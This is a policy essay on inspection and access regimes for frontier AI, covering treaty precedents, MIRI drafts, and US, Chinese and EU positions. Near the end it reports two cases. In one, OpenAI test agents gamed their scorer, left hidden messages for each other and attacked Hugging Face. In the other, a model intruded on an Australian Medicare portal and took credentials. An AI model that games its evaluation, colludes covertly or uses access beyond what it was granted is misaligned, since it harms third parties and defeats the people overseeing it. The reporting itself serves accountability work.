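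States still negotiate over inspections, and Saudi Arabia is a recent example. It wants American help with civil nuclear power, and it has accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement but not the Additional Protocol. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, a Reuters report, describes the inspection text that accompanies the planned US–Saudi deal. Saudi Arabia would give the IAEA access to any place on a "covered site", with at least two hours' notice if inspectors were already on a covered site and at least 24 hours' notice otherwise.

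Those notice periods match the Additional Protocol's, but Saudi Arabia has not agreed to give access to undeclared sites. The text allows uranium enrichment only at covered sites, so a secret enrichment plant would be a breach. But inspectors who suspected one would have no right under the text to visit it, and would have to seek and negotiate a special inspection.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, called the outcome "very satisfactory" but accepted that the Additional Protocol provides more access. His praise deserves slightly less weight because he is also running for UN secretary-general and needs the permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, to support him or at least not veto him. Diplomats told Reuters that the agency's board had approved the text. US lawmakers had not yet approved the wider deal.

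A treaty-minded government might use the same bargain to get access to compute. A country that exports AI chips could sell them on condition that the buyer admits inspectors to the data centres that house them. This might work well on importers, but it would do little to open data centres in the United States, where companies design most of the chips, or in China, which is building its own supply chain. The notice periods would also need rethinking, because an operator could delete a log well within two hours, which is little time to dismantle an enrichment plant and clean up the traces.

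### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, goes further on undeclared sites. Under *Article IX*, any party may request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, at any facility or location on another party's territory or under its control, and the other party must permit it.

The requesting state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Executive Council and the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The director-general checks that the request is in order and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive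 or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

If the members of the Executive Council cannot agree or do nothing, the inspection goes ahead, whereas deadlock in the UN Security Council blocks action. An AI treaty with the chemical weapons rule would let Kenya have inspectors sent to a data centre in Virginia unless an overwhelming majority of council members considered the request clearly unreasonable.

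The convention's Verification Annex gives the host up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site, so five days can pass between the notification and the team's entry. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. The host may also insist on managed access, in which agreed limits on the inspection, such as shrouding equipment, protect unrelated secrets.

A five-day wait is tolerable for chemicals, which leave residues and have to be physically moved off site, but model weights can be sent over a network. An AI version would need a duty to preserve evidence that took effect on notification and required the host government to make the operator freeze its logs and stop large data transfers.

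No party appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, although governments have often accused each other of breaking the convention. Several of the rules probably discourage requests. Whenever possible, a state should first try to settle its doubts by asking the other state for clarification, and that state has ten days to answer. A formal request must include evidence, which may reveal how the accuser's spies obtained it. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser has helped to clear its rival, and if the Executive Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay part of the cost. The unused right may still deter cheating, but this is hard to test, because a long record without inspections could mean either that the deterrent works or that nobody believes in it.

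### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues borrow from both the nuclear and the chemical systems for a much more drastic aim. Their agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models released by 2025 had already exceeded. It would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Many governments that want inspections would reject these limits, but the access provisions are worth studying separately because a treaty with looser limits would need similar ones.

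The members would form a coalition with two organs. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would keep the registers and coordinate the monitoring. An Executive Council would appoint the director-general, set policy and approve challenge inspections. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree on every new measure, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

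The monitoring starts with chips and covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to gather these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and any available serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could mostly stay where they were.

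Inspectors would then watch the chips continuously, using cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared jobs to check that the operator had described them honestly. If the technical body could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This is much harsher than INFCIRC/153, which limits the IAEA's routine inspections to the minimum needed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body's staff would get supervised access to the training code and data.

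Some of this looks feasible. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They concede that sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They would start monitoring the largest sites on the first day and allow two years to reach the smallest clusters.

The draft is weakest on undeclared sites. Any party could request a challenge inspection based on credible information, and the host state would have 24 hours to grant access. But the inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council. While China and the United States were the council's only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution. The accused state would also have to approve the inspection team, and no state would have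 to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council as a reflection of geopolitical realities. They also expect each power to watch the other with its own intelligence agencies, and the draft would forbid parties to interfere with this surveillance. Satellites and informants might well reveal a large secret data centre. But the suspicious government still could not send anyone inside without its rival's agreement, and it might leave the treaty rather than wait.

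MIRI's researchers propose a different rule in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and a majority of eight could approve a challenge inspection. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law, but theirs is the better inspection rule. The United States and China would be less likely to accept it, because eight other governments could send inspectors into their most valuable laboratories.

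A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The draft allows a state to withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests require it, and a government that had decided this seems unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

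The draft treaty would allow members to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, against states that had left or never joined. But a treaty can't authorise force against states outside it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft invokes self-defence, but many lawyers would doubt that an unfinished training run amounts to an armed attack.

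### Beginning with an institution

Other proposals would create the institution first and leave the duty for later. In September 2026, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched an appeal on AI. As A News reported, it calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy models, independent audits and joint mechanisms for reporting serious security incidents. It also proposes that UN members work towards an international institution that could set standards, "facilitate verification" and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA.

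The appeal isn't binding, and facilitating verification is much weaker than having a right of entry. It also leaves open who could order an inspection and what inspectors could see, the questions on which Scher and colleagues are most specific. These limits make it far easier for governments to support, and there is some precedent for creating a body first and strengthening its powers later. States founded the IAEA in 1957, 13 years before the NPT entered into force, and the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol 40 years after its founding. Frontier AI will probably advance too quickly for its inspectors to wait that long for adequate powers.

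Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the agreement they propose. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited sharing of information. They would then make annual confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres but not model weights, and give advance notice of major training runs. After that, they would test inspection methods on each other before opening a formal agreement to all countries. Most of these early steps could be politically binding promises, so states would have no legal duty to give access until late in the process.

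Past arms control agreements offer some evidence about who should do the inspecting. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research sprint run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 31 of these agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty handled 26% and an existing outside body handled 21%.

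Inspectors from institutions tended to have the right to search broader areas, while states that inspected each other concentrated on particular items in more depth. Institutions also conducted nine of the 13 challenge verifications, although they accounted for only about a fifth of all mechanisms. For AI, this suggests a trade-off between wide membership and deep access. An American team under a deal with China might examine the logs of a few named clusters very closely, while an agency with a hundred member states might be able to visit many more sites but inspect each system in less depth.

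The trade-off may be weaker than it looks. Two-party agreements have often dealt with missiles and warheads, which inspectors can count and measure one by one, so the depth of access may depend more on the type of weapon than on the number of parties. The figures also describe the agreements' rules, which may differ from the access inspectors had in practice. And 13 challenge mechanisms are a small sample to generalise from, especially since the best known has never been used.

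Chennery and colleagues recommend bilateral agreements in the near term, with governments overseeing AI laboratories, while states lay the groundwork for an international AI inspectorate. This order is probably the most realistic, because two governments can agree on terms faster than 193 can. The risk is that the United States and China will write rules that suit themselves and then invite other states to join on those terms.

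### What a treaty would reach without the United States or China

The value of any AI treaty depends heavily on whether the United States and China sign it. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues put about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China. If every other state joined a treaty and opened all its sites, but these two did not, inspectors could reach only about 10% of the capacity. These shares are rough because the survey covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

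| States outside the treaty | Capacity open to inspection | Closed capacity for each unit open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| China | 100 − 15 = 85% | 0.2 |
| United States | 100 − 75 = 25% | 3 |
| Both | 100 − 75 − 15 = 10% | 9 |

Even the 85% in the second row is less reassuring than it seems because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers alone have brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. At the rate they assume, 100,000 of these chips working together could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in about 35 days. A treaty without China could therefore cover most of the world's compute and still leave enough chips unmonitored to train a frontier AI system.

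Exemptions can limit inspectors' access as much as a country's refusal to join. Suppose the United States and China both joined but, following the nuclear precedent, each withheld a fifth of its capacity on national security grounds. That would put 18% of the world's capacity off limits to inspectors, 15% in the United States and 3% in China, which is more than if China had stayed out and the United States had opened everything. The withheld capacity would probably also include the systems inspectors most wanted to see.

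Location is also an imperfect guide to control. A treaty that the United States did not join would still cover an American company's data centres in member states, but not its executives or source code in California.

The smaller states have some leverage through the supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of those chips. In principle, their governments could allow sales only to countries that accept inspections. Taiwan could not simply sign a UN treaty, because most states do not recognise it as a state. But it already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and an AI treaty could copy that. It is much less likely that either government would use this leverage against the United States, because both rely on it for their security.

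The middle rows of the table are also the least likely, because the United States and China would each probably agree to open their data centres only if the other did. A treaty would therefore cover either nearly all of the world's leading compute or about a tenth of it.

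## The view that access should stay with national and regional regulators

The US government has rejected international control of AI, so for now any treaty would leave out most of the world's compute. It wants each country to regulate AI for its own people. The European Union is more supportive of UN work on AI, but it too relies mainly on direct orders to companies. Both approaches place the duty on companies rather than states, so neither amounts to an access mandate. People who prefer national or regional regulators would call that an advantage, because a regulator can fine a company or stop its sales, while an international inspector has to ask the host government to do it.

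### The American position

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, The Journal reported.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the policy to the Security Council the next day. He said the United States supports international dialogue on new technologies, but that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). He urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate mainly by sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

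Kratsios had said much the same at an AI summit in New Delhi in February, objecting to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). That month the United States also demanded a recorded vote in the General Assembly on the experts nominated to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. The panel has no power to inspect, and a government that objects even to such a panel is very unlikely to accept inspectors who read training logs.

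The US objection is to international authority over AI in general, whichever UN body exercises it. Lovelace urged the UN to concentrate on its "core missions", including international peace and security, which might have left some room for the Security Council. But Kratsios told the Council in September that dialogue "in this forum and in others" must not drift towards global governance, according to News' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026).

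### Voters, secrets and the race with China

Kratsios's main argument was about democracy. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he told other governments to do the same for their own people. Americans can vote out a government whose AI policy they dislike, but they could not vote out an international inspectorate, and some of the governments overseeing it would not be democracies.

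But American AI systems also affect people who cannot vote in American elections. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can regulate what OpenAI sells there, but an investigator would want the agent's logs, which an American company holds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has argued that national measures are not enough because AI systems and their risks cross borders, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*.

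The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so a treaty would not bypass American voters either. The argument that international access rules bypass voters is stronger against a Security Council order, which needs no vote in Congress, though the US government could veto such an order.

The fear of theft features less in the speeches, though it probably matters more to the companies. Every outside team that holds a copy of a model's weights is another place to steal them from. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of a leak in any year. If one international agency holds a copy, the yearly risk from inspection is 1%. If thirty national regulators each hold one, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

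1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

The 1% figure is invented, but the comparison is a problem for the view that every country should regulate AI for itself. If thirty governments each demanded access to model weights, the companies' weights would be less secure than under a single international inspectorate. The United States could avoid this by keeping the weights at home and sharing only its test results, but other countries would then be relying on American regulators rather than each government regulating on behalf of its own people.

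The risk of theft is also a weaker objection to some kinds of access than to others. A chip count reveals little about how a model works, and a company can remove customers' details from an incident log before handing it over.

A related worry is that the inspectors might work for a rival. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover in UNSCOM's inspection teams in Iraq. Ukraine also had concerns about who would sit on the UN's AI panel. It supported the panel's creation but abstained in the February vote because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the links between Russia's nominee and Russian institutions. Letting states reject individual inspectors, as they can under nuclear safeguards, would partly address this worry. Rivals have also accepted each other's inspectors in two-party arms control, because neither trusted the other's word.

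Trump's argument is mostly about the race with China. He told the Assembly that the United States leads "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. If inspection slowed American companies or gave their competitors useful information, the United States could lose that lead.

However, inspection need not slow anyone down much. Reading logs after an accident doesn't delay a product launch. Testing before release takes time, but the US government already asks companies for up to 30 days to do it, and foreign evaluators could work during the same period.

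The risk of teaching competitors is harder to dismiss. If American models are better, Chinese inspectors would learn more from American labs than American inspectors would learn from Chinese ones, even under identical rules. That is a good reason for the United States to refuse rivals deep access to its models, but a much weaker reason to refuse to let them count chips. It also means American negotiators would want an agreement only after the lead had shrunk, when they would have less to offer China in return.

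### How the United States has used its own powers

A June 2026 US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

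Export controls are a powerful tool because they restrict who may receive a technology as well as where it may go. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

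The episode supports part of the case for national control. The Commerce Department did not need a treaty or nine votes in the Security Council to act, and it immediately affected a company that an international inspector could not have given orders to. A company that has seen this happen will also take a "voluntary" request seriously.

These controls give less support to the argument about accountability. They came from the president and his officials, not from new legislation by the people's representatives, as Kratsios had put it. The Information reported that in early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework. This will make it hard for voters to judge the system, because they cannot read its rules.

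### How Britain's evaluators lost their access

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, tests frontier AI systems for dangerous capabilities, often before release. It does this by agreement with the developers and has no legal power to demand access to a model.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute early access, although it had given access to similar bodies in the United States. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these three models with the institute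 until American authorities had tested them.

A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim unless American evaluators had tested the model first.

On 23 September, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that governments needed "the visibility to understand and assess what AI companies are doing". He said the institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

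The US government changed its mind in October after British lobbying. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it the next day. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described a softer American stance on international safety work and reported that Trump's new AI task force had just told developers to report security incidents. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

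Britain had already built the national expertise that Kratsios recommends, and its institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading companies' models. That expertise was little use for testing models the institute could not access. The White House had only made a request, but the Commerce Department had shown in June what it could do to a company that resisted. Britain had no treaty right to the models, so the United States broke no obligation to it by having the companies withhold them.

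A British statute requiring tests before release would have improved Britain's position somewhat, because the companies would have had to choose between disappointing the US government and delaying their British launches. But many would probably have chosen to delay, and the institute would still have had nothing to test.

### What China has said

China's public position sounds much more favourable to international oversight. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussions within the UN about establishing an international institution to govern AI, according to Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative*. China also voted for the UN's scientific panel. At the Security Council in September 2026, Chinese ambassador Fu Cong called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for an early global framework based on broad consensus, Xinhua reported. He wanted better regulation,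 emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also said that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

Chinese officials also strongly emphasise sovereignty. In its 2023 initiative, as published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" when supplying AI products. China promised to respect sovereignty when it proposed WAICO, its AI cooperation organisation. In August 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson called for respect for "all countries' digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). He was responding to a report that Washington planned to tell its AI partners they could not also join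 rival initiatives. Fu told the Council that each country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services.

Fu's speech, as Xinhua reported it, did not mention inspections, and China does not appear to have said publicly whether it would admit international inspectors to its data centres or laboratories. The speech's two themes are easy to reconcile as long as UN bodies only advise. If a UN body asked to see a Chinese company's training logs, the government would have to decide which theme mattered more.

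China has accepted foreign inspection in other fields, which suggests that it doesn't see all such inspection as a violation of its sovereignty. It has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepts IAEA safeguards at civil nuclear facilities it has offered for inspection, and in both cases it agreed to the terms first. A framework based on broad consensus would also let China agree to the terms beforehand, and it could refuse any inspection rule it disliked without needing a veto.

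China's regulators already have considerable powers at home. Under Article 19 of the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, companies that offer such services to the public must cooperate with official inspections. They must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data and how their algorithms work, and provide technical support. China and the United States disagree about what the UN should do, but each has given its own officials ways to examine or restrict its companies' models. The two countries are also discussing a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though it would not necessarily give either side access to the other's systems.

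### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives a regional regulator some of the broadest formal powers over frontier AI systems outside the United States and China. These powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act presumes that such a model could pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

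A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. For models with systemic risk, it must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there, which gives the Commission a local contact.

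Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they have complied. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The Commission's AI Office may talk to the developer first.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the independent experts who advise it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to conduct the tests. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model questions and receive its answers, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

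This goes well beyond asking the model questions. But the text doesn't mention weights, and a company could argue that handing over a full copy of them is neither necessary nor "appropriate". The Commission could reply that some tests require retraining the model, and it might settle for having its experts run those tests on the company's own computers. Articles 91 and 92 also don't give the Commission the right to enter a data centre and count chips.

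If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores such a requirement up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

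The developers' main duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation under these powers. That isn't surprising after four months, since the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before fining it. It may also have requested documents without saying so publicly. Until a company refuses a request and the Commission responds, it will be hard to know how much access Article 92 provides in practice.

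Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission has no power over a model that an army builds for itself. The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than the American exemption from nuclear safeguards. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes remains covered, so a company could not avoid the rules by also selling its system to an army.

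The other exclusion, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some duties can still affect a model in training if the company intends to sell it in Europe. But if a company never offers the model there, the Commission has no clear right to evaluate it.

### Selling into a market as leverage

The AI Act applies to a company in California or Hangzhou because the company chooses to sell in the EU. It imposes no duty on the US or Chinese government. The Commission can fine OpenAI for refusing an evaluation, but it cannot order the Commerce Department to permit one. If the US government again told companies to keep foreign evaluators out, the companies would have to disobey either the US or the EU, or stay out of the EU market until the two reached an agreement.

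A company that stays out of the EU gives up a market of about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, so the EU has leverage over it. A smaller country that copied Article 101 word for word would have much less. The same company, with a turnover of €30 billion, might make 15%, 3% and 0.5% of its sales in three different markets (these shares are illustrative).

| Share of the company's sales | Yearly sales in that market | Maximum fine (3% of worldwide turnover) | Fine as years of local sales |
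|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | €4.5 billion | €0.9 billion | 0.2 |
| 3% | €0.9 billion | €0.9 billion | 1 |
| 0.5% | €0.15 billion | €0.9 billion | 6 |

In the first market, a company would lose far more by leaving than by paying the fine, and it would probably rather open its model than do either. In the third, the fine would equal six years of local sales, so the threat might make the company leave. Smaller countries would do better to adopt rules that companies already follow for the EU, since a company that has prepared documents for EU regulators can send them to Brazilian ones at little extra cost. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Countries could also ask the Commission to share what it learns, since Article 78 of the Act allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential.

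Two companies have responded very differently to Italy's data protection authority. In March 2023 the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. In January 2025 the authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights. DeepSeek's answer was also hard to reconcile with the Chinese government's request that AI suppliers obey the laws of the countries they serve.

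These privacy cases were not about access to a model's internals, but they suggest that control over market entry gives regulators good leverage over companies that want local customers and little over those that give their models away. Companies can also withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its new models out of the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. If many companies did this, European regulators would have fewer models to examine and customers would have fewer to use.

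A foreign government can also push back. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies, and to restrict their access to American chips. The EU might withstand such pressure, but a smaller country that needs those chips for its data centres would find it harder.

Making access a condition of market entry works least well for systems that a government or company keeps to itself. An American intelligence agency or a Chinese military laboratory doesn't need European customers. A private developer could also use its most capable model only to help build the next one. If it sold neither model in Europe, the Commission would have no sales to block, and only the developer's home government could order it to give access to them.

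## The view that a duty to share incident records should come first

People who want to start with incident records argue that a government that would never let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories might still agree to tell a neighbouring country when one of its own companies' AI systems has broken into computers there. A company can hand over logs without opening a data centre or releasing a model's weights, and a state that has suffered harm has a stronger claim to an explanation than one that only fears it.

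Supporters of this view have a good example in nuclear history. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, states negotiated and adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed it on the day it opened for signature, although the Soviet government had for decades resisted letting foreign inspectors near its weapons.

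### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found they could leave each other messages in an internal software store. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has found.

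METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, could investigate because OpenAI invited it. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI also decided what the team could examine and publish. It chose the dates the team could examine, and the scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation. The team could describe the general terms of its access, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

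METR praises OpenAI's openness and says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise. But the investigators admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their findings, but air accident investigators don't have to worry about whether an airline will invite them back.

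The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had less to work with. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's report and wider research, according to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. None of these gave the Panel access to the original logs, and OpenAI had already decided what METR could publish. The brief makes no recommendations, but it contains probably the best general argument for pooling records, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

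Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. This is slightly unfair, since the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, also blames failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. But they have a point about the evidence. Transcripts of agents reveal very little about which manager approved the test or ignored a warning, so a duty to share incident records would also need to cover the company's internal messages.

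The duty might have to go further still. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks thorough investigators need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. That is close to the access governments don't want to give inspectors. A duty to share only existing records would be easier for them to accept, partly because investigators would learn less about why an incident happened.

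### What Australia could lawfully demand

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there and took internal files and credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

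The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI discovered it in mid-August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The notification went to a general email inbox that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A week before the notification, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

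Suppose Australia wanted the agent's full logs and OpenAI refused. Australian law imposed no general duty on developers to report what their agents did to someone else. The reporting duty for businesses in the Cyber Security Act 2024 concerns ransomware, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Status of Horizon 1 initiatives*. Other Australian rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on their own systems, so that duty falls on the victim rather than the developer.

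The same Act, published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), provides for a Cyber Incident Review Board. The Board can ask a company involved in an incident for documents and, if it refuses, order it to produce them. This is probably Australia's best existing power over OpenAI. It would be hard to enforce against files in California, but OpenAI has a reason to cooperate because it is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney.

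An Australian demand to the US government would work best as part of a criminal case. Both countries are parties to the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime. Under Article 29, Australia could ask the United States to have a company's data preserved for at least 60 days while Australia prepared a formal request for the contents. American authorities could then seek a court order against OpenAI.

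However, the convention's powers serve criminal investigations and proceedings. Its drafters wanted police to be able to seize private data quickly, but only for suspected crimes and with safeguards under national law. A safety agency that only wants to know why an agent misbehaved cannot use these powers. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australian police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no current law.

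Even with a formal report, the police would have had to find a crime that fit the incident. Article 2 of the convention concerns intentional access to a computer without right. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, and OpenAI says its models acted in ways it did not intend. The United States could also refuse a request it thought would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

A separate agreement between Australia and the United States, in force since 2024, lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American service providers. But it covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum for Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data is two. The orders also cannot target American companies, so they are much better suited to obtaining an Australian suspect's emails than to investigating OpenAI.

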